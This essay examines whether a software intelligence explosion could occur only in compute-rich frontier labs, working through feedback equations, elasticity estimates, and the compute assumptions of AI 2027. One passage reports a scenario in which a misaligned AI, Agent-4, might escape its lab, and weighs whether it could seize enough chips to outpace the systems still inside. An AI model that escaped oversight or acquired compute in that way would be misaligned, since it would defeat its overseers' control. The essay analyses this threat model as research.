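# Would a software intelligence explosion happen only inside compute-rich frontier labs?

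## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays roughly constant. Software here means everything in AI development except the hardware: training algorithms, model architectures, data, and the tools that people build around a finished model. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a software improvement makes them better at that work or lets more of them run on the same chips, so they find the next improvement sooner. Experts disagree about whether this feedback loop would keep accelerating progress or fade, and about where it could start. Prominent scenarios, including *AI 2027*, place it inside frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models and control the chips needed to do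 so.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good's "machine" covered both hardware and software, and some of the early mathematics relied on hardware. Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. The question of where an explosion would happen was already under discussion by 2013, when *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer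 Yudkowsky, included one section on local versus distributed explosions and another on the minimal conditions that could start one.

The version that leaves hardware out is more recent. Tom Davidson discussed a "software-only singularity" in a 2023 report on how fast AI might take off. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gave the idea its present name and a simple test for whether it would happen. The same test appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

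### Chips, software and the three uses of compute

Better chips could drive a similar loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. The main difference is delay. Training a new model takes about three months. Getting a new chip design into factories and then producing as many chips as the world already has takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. The slower loops may well be more powerful. The three authors put the chance that a loop would accelerate on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production, though they call these figures very rough.

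Each kind of explosion would also involve different participants. A chip-driven explosion needs suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that depends on building more factories would involve much of the world's industry. A software explosion needs only chips that somebody already owns. It could therefore happen faster and with fewer people, which is why it matters so much who those people could be.

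AI development uses compute, or computing power, in three ways. *Training compute* powers the main run that produces a model. *Experiment compute* is used to test research ideas, before that run or alongside it. *Inference compute* runs the finished model. Once models can do research, it also runs automated researchers, which are AI systems that each do the work of a human AI researcher.

The same chips can often be switched between training models, running them and testing research ideas. Eth and Davidson point out that because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, a company that has just finished a training run can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. But a chip can't run an AI researcher and test that researcher's ideas at the same time. How a lab splits its budget matters for any forecast, and outsiders mostly don't know the split.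 Chan and colleagues want governments to consider asking labs how much they spend separately on human staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, because nobody can properly estimate the strength of the feedback loop without those figures.

### The case for the leading labs

Set out as premises, the argument that a software intelligence explosion belongs to the leading labs runs roughly like this:

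1. Software progress depends on experiments, and the experiments that matter take a great deal of compute.
2. Automated researchers need inference compute to run in large numbers, and they have to be copies of the strongest models to do the job at all.
3. A few frontier labs hold both the compute and the strongest models.
4. Once the loop starts, the leader's advantage grows.

People draw two conclusions from this, often without separating them. The "first there" claim is that a software intelligence explosion would begin in a leading lab before anywhere else. The "only there" claim is that actors without a leading lab's compute could not start one.

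The premises support the first claim well. If labs have more chips and better models than anyone else, they should complete the loop sooner. Davidson and colleagues conclude much the same, that whoever owns the most AI chips and starts with the best algorithms can run the faster explosion and reach advanced capabilities first. The labs also have advantages that do not depend on compute. They use new systems internally before outsiders see them, and Chan and colleagues note that the labs have unmatched data on their own workflows, which makes those workflows easier to automate. Someone who doubted premise 1 entirely could still accept the "first there" claim on these grounds.

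The second claim needs a stronger version of each premise, because outsiders must have too little, not just less than the labs. There must be a minimum size of useful experiment that only a lab can pay for, or a minimum number of automated researchers below which the loop never produces an explosion, rather than producing one later. Premise 3 must also include the claim that outsiders cannot rent, copy or download what they lack.

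It also matters whether the minimum is a fixed quantity of compute or rises in step with the largest training runs of the day. A fixed minimum only delays other actors, because computation gets cheaper. Eth and Davidson cite the usual figure that computation per dollar doubles about every two years. At that rate, an actor with a hundredth of the required compute could afford the full amount after some 13 years on the same budget. If the minimum rises, an actor who stays at a hundredth of the frontier never reaches it, so the claim that an explosion would happen only inside frontier labs is much more plausible.

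Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to misread. Its claim that acceleration widens a lead is correct, but a wider lead doesn't by itself prevent anyone else from starting an explosion. If a rival is six months behind when software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's. If both later move ten times as fast and the rival is still six months behind, the ratio is about 10,000. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of self-improving AI, since it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Yet in this example the rival also has an explosion, six months after the leader. The growing lead can make that second explosion matter less, and it might give the leader the means to stop it.

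### The feedback equation

A short piece of mathematics from the economics of innovation shows more exactly where compute does and does not come in. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of effective research labour. Chan and colleagues write the pace of software progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; below 1, the gain is smaller because they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The larger the exponent β (beta), the faster ideas get harder to find as software improves.

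With human researchers, E grows slowly and for reasons of its own, such as hiring. Full automation ties E to A. There are two ways to see why. If better software means that each automated researcher takes less compute to run, then doubling A doubles the number that fit on the same chips. If better software instead means more efficient training, a lab can train a more capable model on the same chips, and one has to assume that research ability rises in proportion. Chan and colleagues call this second assumption "potentially questionable". Either way E = kA, with k a constant, and substituting this into the equation gives

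dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k^λ · A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. If r is the ratio λ/β, the condition for accelerating progress is r > 1. This r is called the "returns to research effort", and it is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

A toy example from Eth and Davidson illustrates the threshold. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, those doublings last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one needs 1.5 times as many as the one before, the second doubling lasts 1.5 months and every later one takes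 three quarters as long as its predecessor. Ideas still get harder to find in this case, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The threshold between the two cases is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Taken literally, the accelerating version reaches infinity after eight months. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this would happen. He argues that it couldn't happen in this form because each trip round the loop takes some time, and growth cannot reach infinity in a finite period unless that time shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

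Software can also improve quickly during a fizzle. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain of the best systems from software and hardware together.

### What r might be

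The most direct estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues use their results. The central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the explosive threshold of 1. The 90% credible intervals are very wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies wholly above 1.

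Chan and colleagues then work out what the central estimates would imply if they held and nothing else slowed progress. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

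I would not lean on the 17 months.

The averaged λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord gives 1 as the upper bound for λ because people working at the same time duplicate effort. Setting λ to 1 and leaving r unchanged lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

The inputs to these estimates are uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who published in a field, and counting too narrowly or too broadly can bias r in either direction. Chan and colleagues also say r could be higher than estimated, mainly because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. A more worrying problem for both the lab argument and its critics is that all the data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips.

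### Where compute comes in

The condition r > 1 does not include an actor's compute. An argument that only the labs could start an explosion therefore needs a claim about either speed or bottlenecks, beyond the feedback equation.

Speed is the simpler of the two. Ord writes the number of automated researchers as compute multiplied by efficiency, E = CA, and obtains

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

where δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, but it passes 1 at the same point as λ/β does.) The compute stock C multiplies the pace. It leaves the exponent on A alone, and that exponent decides between explosion and fizzle.

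An actor with the same software as a leading lab but a hundredth of its chips would run the loop a hundred times more slowly if λ is 1, and ten times more slowly if λ is 0.5. If the acceleration takes the lab 18 months, it would take the small actor 150 years with λ at 1 and 15 years with λ at 0.5. These are not forecasts, since over such periods anyone would buy better chips and pick up other people's discoveries. But a process that needs 150 undisturbed years is hardly an explosion, and a defender of the "only there" claim could reasonably say that the small actor effectively could not start one. Whether that is right depends a good deal on λ and on how much the small actor can borrow from outside.

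Bottlenecks are harder to settle because Chan and colleagues say they ignore limits from compute and data in the equation above for simplicity. Compute is therefore missing from the condition r > 1 partly by assumption, and its absence is not evidence that a small group could do without a lab's experiments.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add experiments back to the model. Research output now depends on both cognitive labour, weighted by an exponent α, and a fixed stock of experiment compute. The ratio becomes r = λα/β, which is lower than before because α is below 1. After this and other adjustments, their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they think it about 60% likely that progress would at first accelerate. The importance of experiment compute relative to labour affects the condition for acceleration,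 but the amount of compute still does not. That result depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, and the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If substitution is harder, scarce compute sets a ceiling on progress, however many automated researchers there are.

Compute could also affect r itself, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, yields large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low training compute. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower than the historical data suggest if compute stopped growing or grew slowly. An actor limited to small models might then have an r below 1 while a lab has one above 1, in which case the actor's loop would die out however long it kept trying.

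## How AI 2027 and related models place the process in a leading lab

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It is a month-by-month story in which one American company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. The story forks in October 2027 into one ending where the company races on and another where it slows down. When they published, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. They also found it plausible that the events of that year would run up to five times faster or slower.

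### OpenBrain and its compute

AI 2027 begins by placing the process in OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one, and assumes its competitors are "3–9 months behind". OpenBrain keeps that lead by using AI for its own research earlier and more heavily than they do. It trains Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research, and it withholds the next two models, Agent-2 and Agent-3, from the public while its own staff use them.

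The scenario's compute figures come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast*. In it, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s. He expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%. He guessed that between 2024 and the last quarter of 2027, training runs would fall from 40% of that company's compute to 20%, and serving customers from 33% to 13%, while research experiments would grow from 4% to 35%. Running the automated researchers would take only 1% at first and 6% at the end.

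In this forecast, experiments use 35% of the company's compute, about six times as much as the AI systems that design them. Dean keeps those systems at 6% because the company already has plenty of research labour, and running more would leave less compute for testing ideas. He calls this part of the forecast a best guess, so the 35% is not evidence of how real labs behave.

Dean's figures also complicate the label "software intelligence explosion", which implies a roughly constant stock of chips. OpenBrain's average compute doubles during 2027, from 7 million H100 equivalents in the first quarter to 15 million in the last. The share used for experiments also rises, so experiment compute grows more than fivefold within the year. The separate forecast of takeoff speed holds training compute fixed, but in the story the company's supply of research chips grows fast.

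### More labour, much less extra progress

The authors measure the effect of AI on research with a *progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI help. The measure includes the time spent waiting for experiments. The scenario's own text gives these stages:

| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies and speed | Progress multiplier |
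|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not given | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not given | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 copies, worth 50,000 of the best human coder at 30 times human speed | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 copies | 10 |
| August 2027 | not given | not given | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed | 50 |

(Dean's own copy counts are higher, rising from 300,000 to 600,000 over 2027.)

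At the start of 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, which means designing and implementing experiments. Its *research taste*, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Thousands of Agent-2 copies then help find two algorithmic advances. One lets a model reason at length without writing its thoughts as text. The other trains a model to quickly reach answers that previously took it a lot of compute. Together they produce Agent-3, which fully automates coding.

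In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI coders are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million at ordinary speed. Yet algorithmic progress becomes four times faster, not more, which AI 2027 attributes to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. By June algorithmic progress is 10 times faster than normal, but overall AI progress is just five times faster, because about half of normal progress comes from adding compute, and compute is growing at its usual rate. OpenBrain therefore trains its existing model almost continuously instead of starting new giant training runs. It spends a quarter of its compute on experiments, which AI 2027 describes as massive numbers of *small* ones.

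AI 2027 describes the compute limit most directly in its September passage. In the scenario, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 15 million people. Progress speeds up only about fiftyfold because OpenBrain is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments".

Between March and September, the quantity of labour grows about tenfold, while the multiplier grows more than twelvefold. If extra labour brings sharply diminishing returns, as the authors say, the increase in labour can't fully explain the rise in the multiplier. The agents' abilities also change. Agent-3 mostly writes code for experiments that humans choose, whereas Agent-4 chooses better experiments than humans would. This suggests that, in the scenario, the lab gets around scarce experiment compute mainly through better judgement about how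 to use it. That judgement is part of the model, so anyone who obtained the model would have it too.

### From multipliers to months

The timing depends mostly on the multipliers. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define four milestones. A *superhuman coder* does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and more cheaply. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all research tasks. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human researcher, and *artificial superintelligence* is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each gap between milestones, they estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more chips. They then shorten that time by the multiplier, which keeps rising as the work goes on.

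| Gap | Human-only research, median (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | about 3.5 years (a 15% chance of no gap; otherwise 1.5 to 10 years) | 5 to 25 | about 4 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| To artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

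The first row is the worked example in *AI 2027* itself, and it is easy to check. If a gap takes H years of human research, and the multiplier climbs exponentially from p₁ to p₂ on the way, the calendar time is

T = H · (1/p₁ − 1/p₂) / ln(p₂/p₁)

With H = 3.5, p₁ = 5 and p₂ = 25, the formula gives 0.35 years, or a little over four months. It also reproduces the other two medians. Nearly 118 years of human research thus take about ten months. The full simulation has long tails, so its median for the whole process is longer. It runs from March 2027 to April 2028, with an 80% interval that extends past 2100. In the racing ending, the process finishes in December 2027.

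The formula calculates the timing from inputs that are mostly judgement, as Kokotajlo and Lifland openly acknowledge. One example is the multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. Their first estimate of it imagines that everyone at the company works 30 times faster, which leaves a thirtieth of the experiment compute for each hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them with 60% of their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, speculating that frontier research depends more heavily on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best one, then take off about half because copies of one model share its blind spots, which gives 26. A second estimate,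 based on a survey of five current or former lab employees, gives 24. A third gives 417, which they set aside as too high.

The guess about a tenth of the compute also suggests that research slows gradually as compute falls, with no sudden collapse. Extending the same curve to a hundredth of the compute gives something like 13% to 16% of the original speed. This is weak evidence, because the poll had only six respondents and the question concerned human researchers, who would probably suffer less from scarce compute than a vast automated workforce. The extrapolation also assumes that the number of researchers stays the same, and a poorer actor could not afford that many. Even so, this part of the forecast includes no level of compute below which research stops accelerating.

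The superhuman coder is defined similarly. A company has one when 5% of its compute can run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its top coder. This depends on compute *per researcher*, so a company with a hundredth of OpenBrain's chips and staff could meet the definition with the same model. But the forecast defines the progress multiplier only for "the leading AGI project", so it gives no multiplier for the smaller company.

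### China as the second site

*AI 2027* contains a second explosion, in China. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, some of it older and harder to work with, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government pools its companies' researchers, data and chips into one effort led by DeepCent. That still isn't enough to catch up, since DeepCent's weaker models are less help in finding new algorithms. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the learned parameters that let anyone with enough chips run the model.

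By August, China has 10% of the world's compute, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. OpenBrain has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI systems give it a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, and it advances at about half the pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit".

The stated reason fits poorly with the takeoff forecast, because on the 40% curve, halving the compute for experiments would slow the pace by only about a quarter. Some of the remaining gap could come from DeepCent running fewer copies, and some from its building on a stolen Agent-2 while OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3. The scenario doesn't separate these causes, which matters because another theft could close a gap in model quality but not a shortage of chips.

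Even within the AI 2027 scenario, a software intelligence explosion isn't confined to the leading company. China's project gets a tenfold acceleration with half the leader's compute and a copied model. But China has a tenth of the world's AI chips, so its example doesn't show whether a much smaller actor could do the same. The closest the scenario comes to such a case is Russia, whose spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies. AI 2027 says, in a single sentence, that these secrets aren't very useful to a country without a notable AI project of its own, which is a judgement about having ideas without compute or staff.

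In July 2027 of the scenario, trailing American companies release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. The scenario's milestones imply that these companies are then close to an acceleration of their own, five months before OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in the racing ending. But AI 2027 describes their lobbying for regulation and little of their research. An open-weight model, whose parameters are public, matches or exceeds OpenBrain's earlier public model in early 2026, but open-weight models play no further part before the scenario branches into its endings.

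### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the original forecasts with the AI Futures Model. Lifland explains the model in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview released in August 2026. It seems to have been recorded some months earlier, since he treats Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as a recent release.

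Unlike the earlier takeoff forecast, the new model lets the supply of compute grow. It also separates two kinds of research labour that the story had already begun to distinguish. *Coding* covers all the work of implementing experiments, and *research taste* covers choosing and interpreting them, up to setting the overall direction of research. As Lifland recalls the model's output, unlimited coding labour would speed up software research about 15 times if taste and experiment compute stayed at today's level. The speedup would stop there because the lab would have no more chips to run experiments on and no better idea of which ones to run.

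Taste multiplies the value of each experiment, so a lab with five times better taste gets five times as much from the same experiment compute. Lifland therefore expects a very fast explosion, if one happens, to come mostly from taste.

His simplified version of the loop can be written with the same symbols as the feedback equation. Let X be the flow of experiments that an actor's chips and coders allow, T its research taste, and S its accumulated stock of research. Then

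dS/dt = X · T

Each tenfold gain in software efficiency, A, requires β factors of ten in the research stock, so A grows as S^(1/β). Each tenfold gain in A also brings m factors of ten in taste, so T grows as A^m. With X fixed, this gives

dS/dt ∝ X · S^(m/β)

Progress is faster than exponential if m is greater than β, so m/β takes the place of r. As before, the amount of compute affects the speed of progress, through X, but does not appear in this condition. Compute also affects taste, which depends on *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by software efficiency), so an actor limited to small training runs starts with worse taste unless it obtains a stronger model. All of this assumes that taste can keep substituting for experiments, though Lifland expects it to hit a limit eventually.

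The model derives the condition, but the value of m is very uncertain. To estimate m, the AI Futures Project combines surveys on how far the best researchers at AI companies surpass the median with data on how fast AI has moved through the human range in other fields. Lifland says there is essentially no public research on how quickly research taste improves as models become more capable. β has a firmer basis, because the model simulates AI progress from the early or mid-2010s and sets β to match.

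The new model also corrects an error in the original forecast of when automated coding would arrive. That forecast assumed that doubling research productivity would double the rate of progress year after year, without accounting for easy improvements running out. The correction reduced the estimated effect of AI on research before full coding automation and moved the forecast dates later.

Lifland now expects a slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*. On AXRP he gives a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten. (The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder because it only has to replace the company's human coders, without being 30 times as fast and as numerous.) A slower takeoff gives other companies more time. In *AI 2027* takeoff lasts nine months, so a rival nine months behind would begin its own just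 as OpenBrain finished. If takeoff took two years, every rival in the scenario's range of three to nine months behind would be well into its own before the leader reached superintelligence.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Both generations of forecasts borrow from Davidson's 2023 report. His compute-centred model tracks how more spending, better chips and better software increase the effective compute behind AI, and how AI therefore takes over a growing share of tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the returns to research effort, r, in much the same way, counting doublings in the value of AI labour. Their estimates of r are higher, which makes growth more explosive. Davidson's best guess for r in 2022 was 2. They get about 4 if human researchers would need five years to get from an automated median researcher to a superhuman one, and 2.3 if they would need ten. They say their estimates are higher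 because they put more weight than Davidson does on jumps in the quality of thinking, as opposed to the number of copies.

GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025, models the economy as a whole. Investment in compute and AI development automates more tasks, which raises output and funds further investment. The model is useful for studying how much a society would spend on AI and how fast growth might become. But Davidson's model and GATE both work with aggregates and don't include a leader and a follower with different chips, so neither can show whether a small actor's loop would take off.

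### Where the location comes from

*AI 2027* depicts a single leading company. Lifland said on AXRP that when they began writing in early 2024, one company, probably OpenAI, seemed to be ahead, and they projected that forward. The race looked tighter by the time they were close to publishing, but they kept the single leader because changing the number of leaders would have meant changing events throughout the scenario. He now thinks a close race is more likely and that they could have foreseen it, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from a head start in using much more compute, and compute did not stay concentrated in one company.

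Lifland thinks leads could still matter. In a fast takeoff, two months could separate systems of very different ability. The company with better AI would get more value from each chip, so it might be able to buy chips from its competitors, and a government that favoured one company could entrench that company's position. Lifland is unsure how strong these effects would be. They would arise after several companies had begun to accelerate, and would influence which company wins.

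He makes a similar argument about compute to explain why the misaligned Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain instead of escaping. An escaped AI would probably lack the compute to become more intelligent faster than the systems still inside the companies. Leading companies control most of the chips, and it could not take over many of the rest before somebody noticed. It might find a host country with its own chips, though even those are concentrated. Because the argument is about losing a race to better-equipped competitors, it would hold even if the escaped AI's own research were slowly accelerating.

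## Why automated researchers still need compute for experiments

An escaped AI could use whatever chips it seized to think about better algorithms, but it would also need chips to test its ideas. So would anyone else who tried to start an intelligence explosion outside a frontier lab. Premise 1 of the lab argument depends on this need for testing.

An AI experiment usually means training or running a model with something changed. For example, to test whether a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics, a researcher trains one model on the old mix and another on the new mix, keeps everything else the same, and compares their scores. She has to run the test because a model's abilities result from billions of small adjustments during training, and nobody can work out on paper how a change in the text will affect them. The comparison takes more compute when the models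 are larger.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments by splitting the work between two AI agents. The model under test acts as the researcher. It decides what to try and interprets the results, but it can't write or run the code. A second agent does that on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back, and the researcher then picks the next experiment. The cycle ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Only experiments count against the chip budget, so the researcher can reason without limit within the five days.

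Jaffe and Sherburn divided the same eight tasks among 24 human experts and took the best human attempt at each task as their baseline. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, got 2.3 times as much out of each hour of chip time as the experts did (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Good judgement can therefore replace some experiment compute. Here it saves time on one chip, which isn't the same as needing fewer chips, because more time allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more tests in each round. The tasks also fit on one chip and give quick feedback, so we can't infer from them how far judgement would replace tests on very large models.

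Labs use a lot of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An experiment here is any training that did not directly produce the weights of a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, give similar proportions. Dean guessed nearly the reverse for the leading company in 2024, though he may have drawn the line between training and experiments differently.

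### A formula for labour and chips

How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula for the output that comes from given inputs. The usual choice in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour (E in the feedback equation). The weight α describes how much labour matters relative to compute, and the elasticity σ (sigma) describes how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company minimising its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

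When σ is below 1, the inputs are *complements*, so with K fixed, F has a ceiling however large L becomes. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^α · K^(1−α), and extra labour always helps, though each addition helps less than the one before. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and enough labour could make up for having no experiment compute.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, so α is ½, and choose units in which a lab has L = 1 and K = 1. An outsider has as much research labour as the lab but 1% of its experiment compute. (This is generous to the outsider, because automated researchers also run on chips.) If the pace of progress is proportional to F, the formula gives:

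| Elasticity σ | Outsider's speed compared with the lab | Labour the outsider needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 10% | 100 times the lab's |
| 2 | 30% | 3.6 times the lab's |

In the first row ρ is −1, so the outsider's F is 1/(½·1 + ½·100), or just under 0.02. Unlimited labour would remove the ½·1 term and raise F only to 0.02, so extra researchers would barely help the outsider. The same elasticity also limits the lab. With K = 1, unlimited labour would raise the lab's F only from 1 to 2, so millions of automated researchers would at most double its speed.

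Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this production function into the feedback loop. The pace of software progress becomes A^(1−β) · F^λ, in which labour grows along with software quality A while experiment compute stays fixed. For explosive growth they derive three conditions, which in the notation used so far are:

- σ below 1: β < 0
- σ equal to 1: αλ > β
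- σ above 1: λ > β

The condition for σ = 1 is the one Davidson and Houlden used, and the condition for σ above 1 is the original r > 1. The condition for σ below 1, a negative β, is much harder to meet. It would mean that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves, so human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

### What the labs' spending implies about the elasticity

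Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over these years computation became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies were keeping costs down, their response to that change reveals how well one input replaces the other:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute, so σ is the slope of a line through the data. There are 27 data points, each for one company in one year.

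Whitfill and Wu's data vary in quality. Their headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and included people who weren't researchers. Wages came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. For compute prices, they used the rental rates of the chips each company probably had. Their figures for experiment compute are the weakest, because they all depend on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year.

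In the baseline estimate, compute per worker rose steeply as compute got cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, labour can easily replace experiments, and a fixed stock of chips need not prevent a software intelligence explosion.

They then changed the input. As models grow, researchers may need bigger tests to learn anything useful about the biggest ones. What matters could therefore be the number of *near-frontier experiments*, test runs whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest training run of the day. Whitfill and Wu write this number as

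N = x · K / K_train

where K_train is the compute a company uses for training, and x describes how far researchers can scale a test down. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. With N in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

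The reversal comes from prices. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows fourfold, a test at 1% of the size of the largest run costs twice as much. Something like this happened during the decade, when compute got cheaper relative to wages and near-frontier experiments got more expensive. The companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on compute. If we use the falling price of compute, that growing share suggests that the companies were using compute to replace other things, so σ is above 1. If we use the rising price of near-frontier experiments instead, it suggests that they couldn't do without those experiments, so σ is below 1.

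Whitfill and Wu don't firmly choose between the baseline, which uses raw compute, and the version that adds training compute to the regression. They think the baseline has better data. But adding training compute changed the slope completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The near-frontier estimate has a serious problem of its own. The regression is supposed to show how well researchers can replace near-frontier experiments, but the number of those experiments, N, never varies for a given x, because experiment compute is always a third of training compute in this dataset. The R² of 0.98 is high partly because training compute is on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu say this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of experiment compute to training compute changed over time.

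Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, which is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed. A wrong ratio would distort the slope only if the factor by which it was wrong changed over time. Checking for that would take the kind of year-by-year spending data that Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish.

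The robustness checks also leave the baseline looking less secure than the near-frontier result. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or went further below it. The baseline estimate fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards only, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, where research has a ceiling. (Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1.)

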